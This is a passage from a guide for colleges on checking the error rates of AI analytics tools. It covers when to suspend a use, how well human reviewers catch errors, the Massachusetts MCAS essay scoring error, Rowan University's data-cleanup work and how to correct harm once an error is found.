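Staff can't calculate an error rate from the error log, but they can use it to warn colleagues. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gave 577 people an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and found that people used it less after seeing more errors. That is reasonable, but people can't respond this way to errors they don't notice. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found in a user study that teaching people a model's known failure patterns helped them anticipate its errors, though it didn't make people and model more accurate together. A monthly note such as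 "the tool still confuses nursing with pre-nursing" takes little effort.

### When to suspend a use

The college should decide in advance how many errors are too many. Once staff depend on a product, everyone has a reason to call the latest error a one-off. These limits would suit a college that tolerates an error rate of 2%:

| What staff find | What they suspend |
|---|---|
| One wrong answer that affected a level 4 decision | That use |
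| 3 or more wrong answers in a week's 25 | All uses at levels 3 and 4, until someone has found the cause |
| 12 or more wrong answers in a 12-week block of 300 | Every use above level 1 |

The weekly limit is meant to catch sudden failures. If the true error rate is 2%, chance alone will produce at least three errors in about one week in 75. If an update raises the rate to 10%, the analyst has a 46% chance of finding at least three errors in the first week and a 92% chance of doing so within four weeks. A slow rise is easier to detect over the whole block of 300. The chance of finding at least 12 errors in a block is 2% at a true rate of 2% and 82% at a true rate of 5%.

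During a suspension, an analyst answers those questions by hand, so somebody has to keep the old queries and know how to run them. Before restarting the software, the college might require that the cause be known, that the software answer every question in the answer key correctly, and that it make no more than 4 errors in 100 new answers. A product with a 2% error rate would meet that last condition about 95% of the time, and one with a 10% rate would meet it about 2% of the time.

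### "A person reviews the output"

Vendors and colleges often offer this assurance instead of a measured error rate. It can mean that an analyst recomputes each figure, or that a dean skims a paragraph before forwarding it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to rely on skimming.

Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 database questions. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool that wrote queries with GPT-4o and showed them to the user to check and edit. The tool users were about 31% faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those working by hand. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and GPT-4o is now an old model. The tool also kept timing out for one participant, and without that person the tool users' score rises to 50%. Still, seeing the query did not make these users reliable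 checkers. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten submitted a query that also counted surnames such as Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 were plausible results from a query that ran without trouble. People working by hand made 26 such errors.

People who can't read SQL have to rely on a description of the query. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals read plain-language explanations of AI-written analyses of marketing data. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some, but the participants still frequently missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. Without such prompting, people may hardly check at all. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT and were highly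 satisfied with them, though the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. The study found only three attempts to verify the data.

Professionals check more, but they can still miss plausible errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts, who first asked what the AI had done, then checked whether the data made sense once something seemed off. A retention rate of 72% instead of 75% would not seem off, so it might not prompt them to check the data.

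A wrong suggestion can also make people do worse than they would alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better. Tutors usually resisted bad suggestions better than the public did, but not when the AI supplied only written reasoning. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The questions were hard, and the AI's confidence on them was low. People who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time.

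### Whether explanations help reviewers

Explanations sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw an AI-written explanation recovered 47.5% of the time, and they accepted more of its correct answers. This is good evidence that explanations can do more than make people agree with the AI. But people with explanations still failed to recover from more than half of its mistakes, and they could check each explanation against the text of the logic question, whereas a dean reading an explanation of a retention figure has no such text to check.

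Explanations also raise trust, which is useful only if the software is trustworthy. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers' average trust rose from 3.41 with little or no explanation to 3.99 with full explanations. A vendor could quote such a rise as a success, but trust scores don't measure how many errors the engineers caught.

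Showing reviewers the evidence without the AI's judgement seems more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to check facts in cases where the AI was not very confident. Showing them only the evidence it had found, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden judgement was right, and did not lower it when the judgement was wrong. A college could similarly show the reviewer the question, the written definition and the relevant tables, and reveal the software's figure only after the reviewer has worked out their own. Earlier research supports this order, but it takes more effort, so it suits checking 25 answers a week better than checking every answer.

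A college that relies on human review can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Over a term, staff can add 20 answers with known errors to the reviewers' queue, then remove them before anyone acts on them. If the software is wrong 3% of the time and reviewers catch half of the errors, 1.5% of answers will still be wrong after review. This test provides more information than most assurances of human review, but the estimate is rough. If reviewers catch 10 of the 20 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

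### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, a scoring error in Massachusetts got past a much larger human check. A computer trained on human-scored essays gives the first score to essays on the state's school tests, known as MCAS, in grades 3 to 8, and people reread 10% of them, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* from the state's education department (DESE). In grade 10, a person also scores every essay.

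In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the students' essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. ClassCloud, a newsletter, reports that she then reviewed nearly 1,000 essays. After the district's report reached the state, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also rechecked the distribution of scores in random batches of essays. It said the problem was resolved in early August, before families would normally have received full score reports.

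About 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%) had wrong scores, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The article gives an average of one or two affected students in each of 145 districts. That is inconsistent with the total, which works out to nearly ten essays per district. The state described the cause only as a temporary technical issue.

If the human readers had reread a random tenth of all the essays, or some 75,000, they would have seen about 140 of the faulty ones. Those would have been hard to notice among so many, since scorers often differ by a point anyway. The scores may also have gone wrong after the rereading. Either way, a check designed to show that scoring was accurate on average did not expose a fault affecting one essay in 500.

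The teacher knew the student, which the second readers did not. The teacher could also see the essay. Massachusetts DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025) explains that schools received the score for each question and about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8 before the official results. If this essay had been in the other half, the teacher would have seen a surprising zero but had no way to check it. The size of the error also mattered, since a single score one point too low would probably have gone unnoticed.

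The teacher also had someone to tell, and spoke up several weeks before the official window for reporting discrepancies. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) set that window at 6 to 11 August. The state kept a similar window in 2026, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates*. A college should accept reports of errors at any time.

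Mississippi had a similar experience in 2024, though the fault did not involve AI. Our Tupelo's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds* (2024) reports that state officials were concerned about a dip in test results but could find nothing wrong. Many districts recognized the error at once because they could compare the scores with what they knew of individual students. The state confirmed the error about two weeks after releasing the results to districts.

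For AI analytics, this is a reason to send staff the names of the students included in a count. A dean can't tell that 412 is the wrong number of nursing students, but the head of nursing, given the list, might quickly notice that 24 of them are pre-nursing students.

### What Rowan's staff had to do

Rowan University, in New Jersey, connected AI to its own enrolment and course data, and its staff mostly describe working on definitions. When someone asked an early version to show enrolment, it added up every academic year and reported 600,000 students. Anyone at Rowan would have known that figure was wrong, but other errors were more believable. When asked for average aid per student, the software gave an inflated figure because it had included loans and work-study pay along with grants.

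Staff responded by building vetted copies of the data, each with a definition, a list of valid values and an owner, and they let the AI use only those. They made the software break enrolment down by term and apply the official census rules. They also split "aid" into aid awarded, accepted and disbursed, which improved every report, not just the AI's. Campus Technology's *Before AI, Fix Your Data* (2026) gives similar advice, including removing outdated content and making someone responsible for each source.

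Some problems came from record-keeping habits that no vendor could have known about. One department typed prerequisites into a comments field, so the software found nothing in the proper column. Two fields recorded whether a course was for undergraduates, and only one was official. Rowan removed unused and outdated columns from the data the AI learns from, and is still cleaning up older records.

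Staff log each misinterpreted question and periodically use the log to improve the system. Every quarter, they review each use of AI, asking which data it reads, which definitions apply and what audit trail exists. They added instructions and sample questions to the chatbot after finding that people assumed an empty text box meant they could ask anything.

When software acts on records, Rowan requires a person to approve what the AI proposes. In an advising application now under development, the adviser will see a summary of the planned action and decide whether to go ahead. This keeps someone responsible, but the adviser sees the proposal first, as did the people in the experiments who accepted most of the wrong suggestions. Rowan should therefore measure how often advisers catch a bad proposal. Its staff admit that the AI still tends to guess when it should ask, but their account includes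 no error rate, so it is better evidence of the work involved than of the results.

### When someone finds an error

Suppose that in March an analyst checking the weekly sample discovers that, since January, the software has been counting students who took medical withdrawals as enrolled.

The analyst saves the question, query and answer, suspends the affected uses, and searches the audit trail for every query since January that relied on the old codes. Rerunning 160 of them with the correct condition changes 45 answers. Most of the original wrong answers had gone into draft charts, but one had gone to the accreditor and another had produced a list of students with too few credits to keep their scholarships. Five students on that list had withdrawn for medical reasons and should have been exempt. Staff had recomputed their credits before sending the letters and found the totals correct, but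 nobody had checked whether the students belonged on the list.

Tracing the decisions is often the slowest part, because the audit trail records answers but not what people did with them. Staff can make this easier by writing the answer's audit-trail number beside any figure they use at level 2 or above. Otherwise someone has to ask everyone who received one of the 45 answers.

The college restores the scholarships first, since rent may be due. It covers any late fees the mistake caused and tells the five students what went wrong, what it has changed and whom to contact if problems remain. The college also sends the accreditor a corrected figure. The analyst must also look for people the error left out, such as students who should have been offered help. If the error gave somebody money or a place, taking it back may do more harm than leaving it.

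Corrections can change outcomes for students and schools. In Mississippi, 12 students became eligible to graduate after the rescoring and graduated that summer. In Texas, where a computer scores written answers, rescoring raised the ratings of 11 districts and campuses in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*). Requests to rescore the state's tests nearly tripled that year, according to *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026).

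Waiting for requests is a poor way to find everyone affected. Dallas asked for 4,600 tests to be rescored in 2024, and about 44% received higher scores after a person read them, according to Government Technology. The district chose which tests to challenge, so 44% is not the computer's error rate. But students in a district without the staff to make such requests may have kept their lower scores. A college that knows the cause of an error can search for every case itself.

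Finally, the analyst adds the question to the answer key, along with a reworded version, a related question about another term and an invented student with the new code. Otherwise, the vendor might fix only the exact question that failed. As past failures are added, the key becomes better at catching repeat errors but less representative of a normal week's questions, so the college should keep using the random sample to estimate its error rate.
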